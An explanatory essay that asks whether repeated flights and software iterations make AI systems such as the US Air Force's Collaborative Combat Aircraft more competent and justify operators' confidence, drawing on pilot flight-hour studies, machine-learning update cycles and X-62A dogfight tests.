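# Whether repeated testing and use make AI systems competent and their operators rightly confident

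## The claim that AI systems gain experience as pilots do

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is buying to fly alongside its crewed fighters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, they could carry out air combat, ground attack, electronic warfare and reconnaissance, at perhaps a third of the price of a crewed fighter. Pilots in the fighters direct the jets but don't steer them. In an October 2026 test described in ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, an F-22 pilot sent broad tactical instructions to a CCA, and its onboard software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Two designs are in production, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44 (the prototypes' names start with a Y). Trevithick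 (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, gives the Air Force's goal as at least 500 aircraft by 2032, with the first entering service around the end of the decade.

Air forces have long had to decide when a new pilot is good enough to fly in combat, and how others can know it. They now face the same decision about software, and officers in the CCA programme discuss it in the terms of flight training. They say that the software gets better by flying, and that the people who fly with it learn to trust it by seeing it fly. Developers of self-driving cars and other AI systems reason in much the same way, but the comparison with aircrew is most direct in military aviation.

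### How the programme's officers put it

The Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026) is a transcript of a symposium discussion in February 2026 in which three officers made this case. One of them, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, commands the Experimental Operations Unit in Nevada, which works out how to use the new collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs). He said his unit was probably treating the software "like we would a student pilot". The unit starts with the basics, such as staying in the assigned airspace and avoiding other aircraft, and adds harder tasks as confidence grows. The goal is software as good as a highly proficient fighter pilot.

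Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs fighter purchasing, said he bristled when people asked whether the software would be ready on day one. He said the first release is only a starting point, and the companies will keep improving it using operators' feedback. Ideally, Jensen said, a crew that disliked something the aircraft did in flight would report it to the company after the debrief and have corrected software the next morning. He admitted that this might be some way off. Shield AI, one of the software companies, also hopes to fly, update the software overnight and fly again, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*.

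Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, talked more about the people. When the moderator asked how pilots would adapt to software that keeps changing, he said operators needed the aircraft so they could start to get "sets and reps", a gym phrase for repeated exercise. He used the phrase again when discussing trust, which in his view nobody builds in a single event. He also argued for starting early because, under the older practice of finishing development first, the Air Force would begin to build trust in the aircraft only after fielding it.

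Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, made the same point at a roundtable in July 2026, Military Times reported: "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time." He recommended simulators with people in the cockpits because they allow more trials than live flying. He also recalled flying in an F-16 modified to fly under AI control. The testers gathered data in the air, ran a million simulations overnight to adjust the software, and flew again the next day.

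Naval aviators had been drawing the comparison for some time. An article for the U.S. Naval Institute, written before the first Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) contracts, recommended that every pilot, human or not, meet the standard for the Navy's Wings of Gold, the badge of a qualified aviator. In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, Lieutenant Commander Mark Jbeily, a Navy tactics instructor, called those wings "a sign of trust" and asked, without claiming to have the answer, how the Navy could extend that trust to an autonomous wingman.

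This testimony comes from people who build, buy or want the aircraft, and in February it was based on very little flying. Software from the two competing companies had first flown on the prototypes only that month. Helfrich said both programs "performed as expected", with some lessons still to learn about wind. Neither he nor the other two officers gave a count of failures.

### Two claims in one

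The officers are making two claims. The improvement claim is that an AI system performs better with more repetitions. The confidence claim is that operators who watch those repetitions become rightly confident in the system. Jensen's student-pilot remark contains both, since the harder tasks arrive "as we build confidence". There is little reason to separate the claims for a human student, because the flight that teaches the student also shows the instructor how the student is doing.

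An AI system's competence can easily change without a matching change in its operators' confidence. Suppose a program that brings a jet back into formation after an attack makes a dangerous approach once in every 50 attempts (the figures are invented). Engineers find the cause, and the corrected program does so once in every 200, so the system has improved. But a pilot who has watched ten attempts by each program has probably seen nothing go wrong with either, because the chance of ten clean attempts is about 82% for the faulty program and 95% for the corrected one. The pilot may well have felt as sure of the first program as of the second.

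Now suppose the engineers leave the faulty program unchanged. They fly it 2,000 times, in the same mix of weather, formations and traffic as in service, and record every dangerous approach. They find about 40. Operators who study that log know roughly how often the program errs and can keep their distance accordingly. Their confidence is well founded, although the program has not improved.

Kendall came close to making this distinction himself. In Military Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* (2026), which covers the same roundtable, he said that once AI decides better than a person whom to kill, the AI should decide. "But you got to be confident of that," he added. Better performance and confidence in it require different evidence. Checking the claim of improvement requires testing an earlier and a later state of the software on the same task and comparing the results. The claim about confidence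 is partly about people, so checking it also requires finding out what the operators saw, what they concluded, and whether a bad system would have looked any different to them.

Only a few of the people who need to be confident in the uncrewed jets can watch the repetitions. Jensen spoke of a strike force of 150 aircraft whose crews must all believe that the uncrewed jets will stay in their own block of airspace. *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026), a retired general's summary of the panel, stresses the same need. Many of those crews will have seen few or none of the repetitions and will depend on the testers' word. Their confidence will be closer to the trust people place in a pilot's wings when they have never flown with the pilot than to trust that grows from personal observation.

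Under the contracts described in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, a company collects its full licence fee only if its software meets operators' needs and satisfies their feedback. This gives companies a good reason to fix what operators dislike, but it is less certain to reward them for fixing a rare fault that no operator has yet encountered.

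### What changes when software learns

The claim that AI systems improve with experience depends on what it means for software to learn. Programmers write the rules for ordinary software, but a learned model's behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called parameters, which determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. For an aircraft, the inputs might be the positions and speeds of everything nearby, and the output might be the next turn or change of thrust.

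Training sets the model's parameters. A computer repeatedly runs the model on examples or simulated situations, scores each result by a measure the engineers have chosen, and slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have raised the score. When the engineers stop training, the parameters stay fixed. These parameters and the ordinary code around them make up a version. Retraining the model or making even a small change to the code creates a new version.

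A student pilot learns from fifty sorties, but a version in this sense has the same parameters after them as it had before the first. The sorties produce data, which engineers use to build a different, improved version. Jensen listed it as an advantage that an autonomous aircraft needs no proficiency training. This is an advantage, since a fixed version does not lose skill without practice, but for the same reason it does not learn while flying. Engineers can build systems that keep adjusting their parameters during use, but in the cycle that Jensen and Kendall describe, the changes happen between flights. The introduction to an episode of *Aerospace Advantage*, the Mitchell Institute's podcast on air power, describes this more exactly as continuing to "train the autonomy after landing".

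An iteration is one pass through the cycle of running a system, finding its faults, changing it and testing it again. Officers use the word constantly. One iteration may include a hundred flights, and one in simulation may include none.

Which software is learning also matters. CCA carry two layers of software. Flight autonomy is the safety-critical layer that keeps the aircraft flying and within its limits. Mission autonomy, which Jensen called "the pilot in the seat", decides what the aircraft does to carry out its task. At take-off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, a human gives the order to go, the mission autonomy acts on it, and the flight autonomy gets the aircraft off the ground.

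The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a government-owned standard interface, connects the two layers. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents it as a way to put any company's mission software on any aircraft that follows the standard. Companies can then revise their mission software often without changing the safety-critical layer.

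This makes it awkward to speak of an aircraft's experience. On one flight in February 2026, a YFQ-44A switched in mid-air from Shield AI's mission autonomy to Anduril's. The airframe and its flight autonomy were in use for the whole flight, but each mission system, the "pilot" in this comparison, was in use for only part of it. The U.S. Air Force has since put six companies under contract for mission autonomy, and plans to name a main supplier for the first batch of aircraft by the summer of 2027. Epperson expected the software to change "quite a bit" before it reaches the squadrons. Operators who practice with it in 2026 are therefore watching versions that they will not take into combat, perhaps from a company that will not be chosen as the main supplier.

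### Competence, confidence and justified confidence

Speakers in this field use "trust" for three separate things: how good a system is, how people feel about it, and whether that feeling has a sound basis.

Competence is how well a given version performs a stated task under stated conditions. Kendall's F-16 flight shows why the definition needs all its parts. The two aircraft were manoeuvring against each other above a floor of 10,000 feet, and he said that whenever they sank to it, the AI popped the aircraft back up and resumed the manoeuvre. He judged it already as good as the best human pilots, "at this at least". He was right to limit the claim, because one flight showed him one version doing one kind of task. It offered no evidence about choosing whom to kill, which he said in the same talk he was prepared to hand over to AI once AI did it better.

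Operator confidence is a person's belief that the system will do what is asked of it. It shows in what the person says and in how much they rely on the system. For example, pilots in CCA simulations asked to see less data once they had grown used to the software. A pilot's confidence can be higher or lower than the system's quality warrants.

An operator's confidence in a system is justified only if it matches the system's actual reliability and rests on evidence that could have revealed a bad system. The second condition rules out lucky guesses. A pilot who believes a brochure may happen to be right, but the brochure would have read the same if the product were poor. Repeatedly watching a demonstration that avoids every situation in which the software tends to fail gives the pilot no better evidence.

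Some officers want operators to understand the software as well as observe it. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, on keeping the human brain "wrapped around the decision space", and Jensen would like to ask a language model, after landing, why the aircraft did what it did. Such explanations could expose faults that don't show up in a string of successful flights. But inaccurate explanations could also make pilots more confident without justification.

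In statistics, a confidence level, such as 95%, measures how strongly test results support a bound, for example that a system fails less than once in a thousand flights. It describes the results and the method behind them, not how confident any person feels.

### Why cars and software agents come in

CCA are too new, and too few have flown, to settle either claim. The Air Force has announced milestones such as a contract or a first flight, but these do not show the failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per flight hour, mile or task.

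Self-driving cars provide far better data. Companies have driven them for many millions of miles on public roads, and they record both crashes and disengagements, the moments when the automation hands control back or a human takes it. People drive the same streets, so the cars' record can be compared with a human one. Slides on the website of the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), recommend that aviation borrow the practice of counting miles per disengagement, on the ground that the figure "verifies performance, builds trust". That phrase combines the improvement and confidence claims, as the CCA panel did. The cars are still an imperfect guide to combat aircraft, because they don't operate under enemy fire.

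Software agents are programs, most of them built on language models, that carry out tasks of many steps on a computer, such as finding and repairing a fault in a company's code. They matter chiefly for the confidence claim, because a developer can log each time a user approves, checks or stops an agent's action, and can follow the same user over months and several versions. These logs can show whether people's reliance on a system grows faster than its competence. The stakes are usually lower than a pilot's, and users can often undo the damage, so they may stop checking sooner than they would with an armed jet flying beside them.

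## What flight hours do for aircrew

When officers compare CCA software with a student pilot, they assume that flying makes people better pilots. Air forces spend heavily on that assumption, but for a long time they had little data to support it. In 1986 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that most Air Force fighter pilots flew more than they needed to qualify as combat ready, but less than the service thought full combat capability required. GAO's main complaint was the shortage of objective data for managing the flying programme. Three years later, GAO reported in *Aircrew Training* that data now existed that could link flying to performance and safety, but that the services needed another 5 to 10 years of analysis before they could design training around them. Bigelow (2003), in *Models of operational training in fighter squadrons*, still called it "difficult historically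 to justify any specific amount of flying".

### Career hours and recent hours

The best-known attempt to fill the gap is a pair of studies, published in 1990 and 1992, by Colin Hammon and Stanley Horowitz of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. Jennifer Kavanagh sets out their data and models in *Determinants of Productivity for Military Personnel* (2005), a research review for RAND, another defence research institute.

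Hammon and Horowitz chose tasks that produce a score and examined how the score varied with aircrew's flight hours, both over a whole career and in the past week or month. The data on carrier landings came from F-14 and A-7 pilots in one Navy air wing between June 1985 and October 1987. Each landing had a grade from 0 (dangerous) to 5 (perfect, and rarely given), and 86% were at least satisfactory. The researchers also had 649 observations of Marine Corps bombing, with an average miss of 83 feet, and 1,352 observations of air combat from exercises in which highly trained pilots imitated Soviet tactics. The 1992 study added 477 observations of parachute drops from C-130 transport aircraft.

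The table gives the results that their fitted models predict, as RAND reports them.

| Task | Effect of career hours | Effect of recent hours |
|---|---|---|
| F-14 carrier landing, chance of a satisfactory grade | 79% at 500 hours, 93% at 4,500 | 83% after no flying in the past month, 88% after 45 hours |
| F/A-18 bombing, miss distance | 97 feet at 500 hours, 76 feet at 3,000 | 100 feet after no flying in the past week, 58 feet after 15 hours |
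| Air combat, chance of shooting down the opponent | 35% at 500 hours, 49% at 4,000 | up about 3 points for every 10 hours in the past month |
| Air combat, chance of losing to the opponent | 14% at 500 hours, 3% at 4,000 | down about 1 point for every 10 hours in the past month |
| C-130 drop, miss distance | 117 yards when the copilot has 500 hours, 85 yards at 3,000 | 125 yards when the navigator has flown 25 hours in the past 60 days, 90 yards at 125 hours |

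Hammon and Horowitz concluded that career hours had the larger effect overall, though recent flying was worth far more hour for hour. In their bombing model, an hour flown in the past week brought the bombs 2.65 feet closer to the target, about as much as 280 career hours. But the average pilot had flown only 4 hours that week. If the Marine Corps cut flying by 10%, this pilot would lose 0.4 hours a week, and accuracy would worsen by about a foot almost at once. If the cut lasted until career totals were also 10% lower, the pilot would have about 160 fewer career hours, and the bombs would land another foot and a half from the target. Hammon and Horowitz suggested that pilots master a skill through long experience and keep it sharp by flying recently.

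These gains are real but modest, and equipment and conditions mattered more. Using an automatic instead of a manual bomb release shortened the average miss by about 65 feet, while a thousand extra career hours shortened it by about 9 feet. In the A-7 landing model, darkness cut the odds of a satisfactory grade nearly in half, about as much as having 1,200 fewer career hours. Flight hours are therefore little help in comparing two pilots' performance unless both flew similar equipment in similar conditions.

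One much larger figure in the review is almost certainly a mistake. According to the summary, a 10% cut in career hours would raise the share of unsatisfactory F-14 landings from 14% to 24%. But in the review's table, the predicted share is 21% even for pilots with only 500 hours. The appendix gives the rise as 6.9%. If that means 6.9% of the original 14%, the cut would add about one unsatisfactory landing per hundred.

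In the parachute drops, accuracy improved with the copilot's career hours and the navigator's recent hours, but Hammon and Horowitz found no significant effect of the copilot's recent hours or the navigator's career hours. Adding up the whole crew's hours would have hidden these differences.

All these results come from comparing pilots who happened to have different numbers of hours. RAND points out that the most proficient pilots tend to stay in the service longest, so some of the apparent benefit of 4,000 hours may come from weaker pilots leaving who would have scored badly at 4,000 hours too.

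### Red Flag and the first ten missions

In war, weaker pilots leave faster because many of them die. This makes it hard to interpret the most famous claim about combat experience, which led the US Air Force to create its Red Flag exercise.

Crews have flown in the Red Flag exercise over the Nevada desert since 1975. According to Nellis Air Force Base's *Red Flag*, Colonel Richard "Moody" Suter was the driving force behind the exercise, with backing from General Robert Dixon, the head of Tactical Air Command. They wanted to give crews the experience of "those deadly first ten combat sorties" without the danger. An *In Flight USA* article, also titled *Red Flag*, quotes the lesson that people at the exercise drew from Vietnam: "if you survived the first ten missions your chance of survival went up dramatically."

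The Air Force had reason to worry about its training. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that, over Vietnam, the service never shot down more than two enemy aircraft for each one it lost, and at the worst point it lost more than it shot down. Project Red Baron, the service's own study of these battles, found several causes. Torch's *Findings in the Project Red Baron Report*, an Air Force fact sheet, says that crews who were shot down had rarely seen the aircraft that attacked them. Crews of multi-role fighters had so many kinds of mission to practise that they seldom mastered air combat, and few had ever flown against anything like the enemy's small, agile fighters. This evidence supports more realistic practice, but it does not include a count of losses by how many missions crews had flown.

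Red Baron's data were also poorly suited to such a count. In a study for the Air Force, *Analysis of Air-to-Air Combat Data and the Effect of Pilot Learning*, Millikam and Frick (1970) searched the records of three wars to see whether pilots learned from repeated combat. They noted that the Red Baron records gave the results of individual fights, but that nobody had published how many fights each pilot had been in before. They called the overall evidence inconclusive.

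In *Systems Analysis Problems of Limited War* (1966), Herbert Weiss, an analyst at Litton Industries, calculated a fighter pilot's chance of dying in his first "decisive combat", his second, and so on. He counted a combat as decisive if the pilot either died or scored a victory. The records came from Manfred von Richthofen's fighter wing and French units in the First World War, and from a German wing in the Second. The chance of death fell very steeply over the first five decisive combats and settled at about 2% after roughly ten.

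This resembles the Red Flag claim, except that it counts decisive combats rather than missions, and pilots could fly many sorties without meeting the enemy. On Weiss's curve, the chance of death fell by a factor of about twenty in five fights. He thought this was more likely because the least skilled pilots had been eliminated than because pilots had learned.

An example with invented figures shows how this could happen. Of 100 new pilots, 50 have a 50% chance of dying in each fight and the other 50 have a 2% chance. About 26 die in the first fight. By the fifth, only 3 of the weaker pilots are left among 49 survivors, and the loss rate is down to 5%. It falls to 2% by the tenth, although no pilot has learned anything.

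Weiss calculated what mixture of pilots would produce his curve if skill never changed, and found that most would have to be either very good or very bad. Millikam and Frick rightly objected that this result followed from his assumption and gave the assumption no extra support. They also found it hard to explain figures from Korea, where the US Air Force claimed about three victories for each loss in late 1951 and at least twelve in 1953. Its pilots may have learned, its weaker pilots may have gone, or the enemy's pilots may have got worse. They guessed that learning and selection both contributed. To separate the two, they proposed controlled experiments, perhaps in simulators, where a pilot who lost could fight again.

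If pilots learn in their first fights, Red Flag's ten realistic practice missions should make each of them safer. If the curve is mostly selection, the practice will help mainly when commanders use it to find weak pilots and move them to other work. Weiss estimated in one of his models that selection alone could make an air force about three times as effective in a long campaign. He assumed that 80% of pilots survived being shot down and that the air force rescued all the survivors, returned those with at least one victory to combat, and gave the rest other flying duties.

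### Practice, fading and overconfidence

Better evidence that practice itself matters comes from the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. *Does a Technical Education Improve Tactical Performance?* (DePalma and Brobst, 2008) describes how CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy, studied more than 5,700 laser-guided bombs dropped in those wars. The analysts counted a hit if the bomb landed within 50 feet of the aim point, and left out drops affected by faulty equipment. For each remaining drop, they used flight schedules and logs to find what the crew had flown in the preceding few days and months, in the current training cycle and earlier in their careers.

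Hit rates ranged from 64% to 89% between squadrons, and the analysts could explain this spread by crew experience and how commanders paired crew members. Seniority added 10 to 20 percentage points to a crew member's hit rate. Having dropped laser-guided bombs in combat on the previous deployment added another 15. Joining the squadron early enough for its concentrated training before deployment added 10 to 20, and frequent flights over land in the past week added 15.

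The effect of preparation is clearest among junior crews on their first deployment. Those who joined late, had flown little over land in the past week and had no senior leader hit their targets on about 30% of their first combat drops. The figure was about 45% for those with early training but without recent flying over land or a senior leader, and 70 to 75% for those with all three. These gaps can't be explained by weaker pilots leaving over time, since everyone in the comparison was at the start of their career. Squadrons may have given their more promising juniors better opportunities, but that probably doesn't explain all of a roughly 2.5-fold difference. A degree in engineering or science made no detectable difference once the analysts had allowed for flying experience.

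The gains from concentrated training also faded, so crews had to refresh their skills about every two months. Air wings that couldn't do so arrived in combat with lower hit rates. Senior pilots needed recent practice too. One who had joined late and flown little over land in the past week hit about 50% of the time on the first combat drops, well below a well-prepared junior pilot with a senior leader.

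Experience can make a pilot overconfident in this way because his logbook total never falls, even when his skill does. DePalma and Brobst measured hits but not the pilots' confidence, so their figures don't show how often this happens. Still, if a senior pilot had been away from the task for a few months, he and his commander would expect far too much of him if they judged his readiness by his career total.

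The CNA estimates have held up to some extent on new data. The analysts built their model on combat up to and including Afghanistan, then checked it against Iraq. For example, the model predicted that junior pilots who had joined early would hit on 70 to 85% of drops, and they hit on 78% in the combined data from the two wars. But the crews in both wars faced only low to medium threats, and DePalma and Brobst warn that a different kind of war might require different estimates.

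### The 1,500-hour rule

Airlines and regulators often need a simple threshold, and most use flight hours. Since 2013 the United States has generally required airline first officers, or copilots, to have 1,500 hours. Congress ordered the change after a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, in 2009, although both of its pilots had more than 1,500 hours. Pilots' unions defend the rule as a safety margin. Regional airlines, which hire most new pilots, reply that many people build up the hours in light aircraft, where they learn little about airline work. The rule partly accounts for differences in training, since former military pilots can qualify with 750 hours and graduates of some aviation degree courses with 1,000.

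*Flight Hours and Flight Crew Performance in Commercial Aviation* (2012) tested whether the usual flight-hour thresholds separate better pilots from worse ones. Trained observers sat in airline cockpits for six weeks and recorded how crews handled their flights. Technical measures showed no statistically significant difference between first officers above and below 1,500 hours, or between captains above and below 5,000. Non-technical measures showed minor differences that depended on the makeup of the crew. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers said there was "little or no scientific evidence" behind the thresholds.

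The result is evidence against 1,500 hours as a sharp dividing line, but it doesn't show that hours are worthless. Only 17% of the first officers were in the low-hour group, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The observations were anonymous, and some pilots may have appeared more than once. An airline also chooses and trains its low-hour pilots, and presumably turns away many who would have done badly. Accidents are too rare for six weeks of ordinary flights to reveal much about them. Hammon and Horowitz's landing figures rise gradually, from 79% satisfactory at 500 hours to 83% at 1,500, but they come from a fitted smooth curve, which would have hidden any jump at a particular number of hours.

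The one clear difference in how the pilots flew was that first officers with fewer than 1,500 hours left the autopilot on until a significantly lower altitude than their senior colleagues did. They therefore got less practice at flying by hand on each approach, although both log the same time.

### What makes a pilot's hours informative

Flight hours are an imperfect but informative measure of a pilot's competence. Their usefulness depends on four facts about people that air forces rarely need to state. Each fact can be used to test whether a machine's hours should be interpreted in the same way.

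A pilot's past flight hours bear on the next flight because the same person flies both. Hammon and Horowitz relied on this when they related pilots' landings to their earlier flying. Skills fade, which weakens the connection, but they fade at a fairly predictable rate, so an instructor can allow for this by asking when the pilot last flew. The relevance of a machine's record depends on whether the same system will fly the next mission and, if it has changed, whether anyone knows by how much.

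Pilots learn during the flight. A pilot who comes in too high on one approach can correct the next one a few minutes later, before anyone has held a debrief. Having dropped laser-guided bombs in the past week added 5 to 10 points to the hit rates that DePalma and Brobst report. Instructors speed up this learning, but it can happen without them. For a machine, one has to ask whether it improves by doing the task or only through what somebody does with the results afterwards.

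Skill partly transfers to unfamiliar situations. Flying over land improved bombing even when the crew dropped nothing, and pilots who had spent their time ashore as instructors or test pilots later hit more targets than those who had held other posts. But junior crews did 15 to 20 points worse when they first switched between satellite-guided and laser-guided bombs, perhaps because the two procedures interfered with each other. The U.S. Naval Institute article on autonomous wingmen notes that a qualified F/A-18 pilot is not qualified to fly a P-8, a large patrol aircraft. A machine's record should therefore come with evidence of how well it does on tasks the record doesn't cover, and of where it fails.

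Colleagues can foresee a person's typical errors. Naval aviators go through the same long, documented training, and they rely on one another to behave in what the U.S. Naval Institute article calls a "predictable, consistent, and effective manner". An experienced leader knows roughly what a new wingman will find hard and can plan around it. This may partly explain why junior crews hit 10 to 15 points more often when they flew with a senior leader, though the CNA analysts guessed that senior leaders divided the work better. A similar test for a machine is whether the people who fly with it can predict what kind of mistake it is likely to make, and in what circumstances.

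## How a test cycle improves a learning system

A fixed version of an AI system doesn't improve through use, so what the system gains from experience depends heavily on the people and tools that turn records of that use into a better version.

### One iteration, step by step

In the earlier invented example, a program brings a jet back into formation after an attack and makes a dangerous approach once in every 50 attempts. Engineers begin the cycle by flying the program, or running it in simulation, and logging all the model's inputs, such as the positions of nearby aircraft, and the turns and changes of thrust it outputs. The log also has to identify the version. Without the inputs, the engineers would know that an approach went wrong but couldn't recreate it.

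Next they decide what counts as a failure, such as the jet coming within 300 feet of its leader, and search the log for failures. They add anything the pilots disliked, because pilots notice faults that nobody thought to define. Then they sort the failures by severity and circumstances. Suppose most of the dangerous approaches happened while the leader was turning.

Finding the cause is harder than in ordinary software, where a programmer can often point to the faulty line. A learned model's behaviour comes from all its parameters together, so engineers replay the bad approaches in simulation and vary one thing at a time. The fault could lie in any of four places:

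- The training data may contain few examples of a turning leader.
- The training objective, which is the measure that scores each attempt, may reward a quick return and barely penalise getting too close.
- The ordinary code around the model may deliver the leader's position half a second late.
- The simulator may let the jet slow down faster than the real one can, so that the model brakes too late in the air.

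Engineers then change the part at fault. They may be able to fix late data with only a few lines of new code, but after any of the other repairs they have to retrain the model.

Before releasing a new version, developers run the old tests again along with new ones. Training adjusts parameters that the model uses for everything, so a repair can break something that used to work. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, measured a severe case of this in a language model that they taught several batches of facts, one after another. After five later batches, the model retained only about 19% of what it had learned from the first. When they mixed some of the old material into each new round of training, it retained 85%.

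Once the new version passes, the developers release it and begin logging again.

### Learning during use

Most AI systems, like the aircraft software, learn nothing while they operate. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) point out in *Learning on the Job* that developers rarely, if at all, update a software agent's parameters after release, so an agent that resolves a difficult request today has to start from scratch when the same request comes back tomorrow. Updates are rare partly because each one risks making the agent forget what it learned earlier and requires new evaluation and safety tests.

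Liu and colleagues similarly complain that retraining produces a different file, so the operator has to redo the test reports, reviews and outside approvals that refer to the old one. They propose writing new facts into the rounding gaps of a compressed model, so that the operator can always recover the original file exactly. But they don't claim that the original's test results carry over to the updated model.

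A developer can also let an agent keep notes instead of changing its parameters. Tablan and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the memory system they tested, gave an agent 97 simulated requests from bank customers, four times each. After every attempt, the agent could store a short rule to look up later. Its success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent without memory when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also saw the correct actions after a failure. Because the four rounds used the same requests, the gain mainly shows that an agent can reuse what it learned about a request it has seen before, rather than that it is competent at banking in general.

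The system changed during this experiment even though the model's parameters did not. Each new rule can alter an agent's behaviour much as a code edit would, so a test result applies to a particular state of both the model and the memory.

Other companies frequently retrain the model itself. Cursor, a code editor, includes a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the company trains Tab on whether users accept its suggestions. In a simplified version of the scoring, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If users accept a suggestion with probability *p*, its average score is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance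 is above 25%. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures cover the same amount of work, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected far fewer.

By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that a full cycle takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into scores, adjusts the parameters, checks the new version for regressions and releases it. In a live comparison, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by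 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and it gives no margins of error.

Even these models don't learn during a task, but a programmer may be using a newer version after lunch. The method also depends on an enormous number of users who react within minutes or hours. Test pilots can't supply nearly as much feedback, though each of their comments may be much more detailed.

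### The X-62A flights

The F-16 in which Kendall flew under AI control was the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat test aircraft that the US Air Force Test Pilot School operates in California. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to test AI agents in dogfights, or close-range air combat. The aircraft made 21 flights for these tests between December 2022 and September 2023, always with safety pilots on board who could switch the AI off.

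Four organisations supplied agents for the first flights. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the team had no major problems but found some differences from the simulated results. The Air Force Research Laboratory was testing its own agents at longer range on the same aircraft, and the two groups shared 12 flights that December. It's unclear how many of those 12 count towards the 21. More flights followed in April 2023. In September the X-62A spent two weeks flying against an F-16 with a human pilot, first defending and then attacking, and the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other.

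Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, one contractor's account, describes a complete test cycle. After early flights, pilots told the engineers that the agent was too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot, and suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to the distance from the target. The engineers added this rule to the training as a constraint. The company reports "immediate improvements in precision and safety" but gives no figures.

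The Washington Times (2024) reported that the team retrained agents daily, and Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, told reporters that software changes often happened overnight. Engineers then uploaded the changes while the aircraft was taxiing or already in the air, according to Aerospace America. They could fly software that might perform badly because, as Valpiani put it in Airman Magazine's *The AI Test Force*, the aircraft and crew were "never really at risk".

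A single flight contains too few dogfights to train a model, but it can reveal errors in the simulator or the scoring. Once engineers have corrected them, the model can train in simulation before the next flight. This helps explain the million overnight simulations that Kendall described in Military Times.

Much of the change was ordinary engineering. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. In one four-week period, the team changed more than 30,000 lines of code and refined up to 8 million learned parameters in each agent (The Aviationist, 2024).

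Neither number measures improvement. An edit can fix a fault, add a function or undo an earlier edit, and one training run can change every parameter without improving the model. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who ran the programme for DARPA, said that flying with the AI "wasn't terribly different" from flying with a student, though a student would have learned from the flights without engineers.

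The results of the dogfights would be more informative, but officials told Defense News only that the agents had performed well, and declined to say how often they beat the F-16. Hefron said the purpose was to show that the team could test such agents safely in air combat. The flights provided evidence of that, since the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights.

Shield AI says that before its agents flew, it expected them to kill the opponent in more than 90% of offensive matches and die in fewer than 10% of defensive ones. The company doesn't say how they performed in flight.

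The closest thing to a published result is Kendall's description of his own flight as "roughly an even fight" against a pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours, which DefenseScoop reported. He thought the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot. Hatch and Kozaitis's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* dates the flight to 2 May 2024. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that the flight tried three versions in about 10 to 12 situations. That is about four situations for each version, far too few to tell which was best.

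Five months earlier, Kendall had given a stronger verdict after a DARPA briefing on crewed and uncrewed fighters. "The AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test," he said, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*. He may have been talking about a different kind of test, so we can't tell from the two remarks whether the agents got better or worse. To show improvement, the team would have to publish how an early and a late version did in the same set of fights.

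A later project on the X-62A, called Have Remy, relied heavily on selection. In 2025 Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents to evade missiles and moved the best of them through increasingly realistic simulations. Students at the Test Pilot School then tested at least five of them in about six flights. Discarding weak agents raises the average quality of those that remain even if no agent improves, as the loss of weak pilots did in Weiss's explanation of combat survival. Lockheed Martin also claimed to have debugged and tested updates within hours, but The Aviationist (2026) found it unclear whether the flights formed a repeated cycle of training and flying.

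The participants told Aerospace America that they wanted to know whether behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to a real jet, and all of them judged that it had. They weren't measuring how often the agents escaped, which was impossible in some scenarios. Some of the learned behaviour was strange. One agent began a left turn by banking right and pushing the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. Before engineers can decide whether to train such a manoeuvre out, somebody has to judge whether it is a fault or a good idea that human pilots don't use.

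Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes how, in April 2026, agents used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards another aircraft. Lockheed Martin (2026) has since reported 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. This is a larger sample than Kendall's ride, but without a comparison between versions it is no better evidence of improvement.

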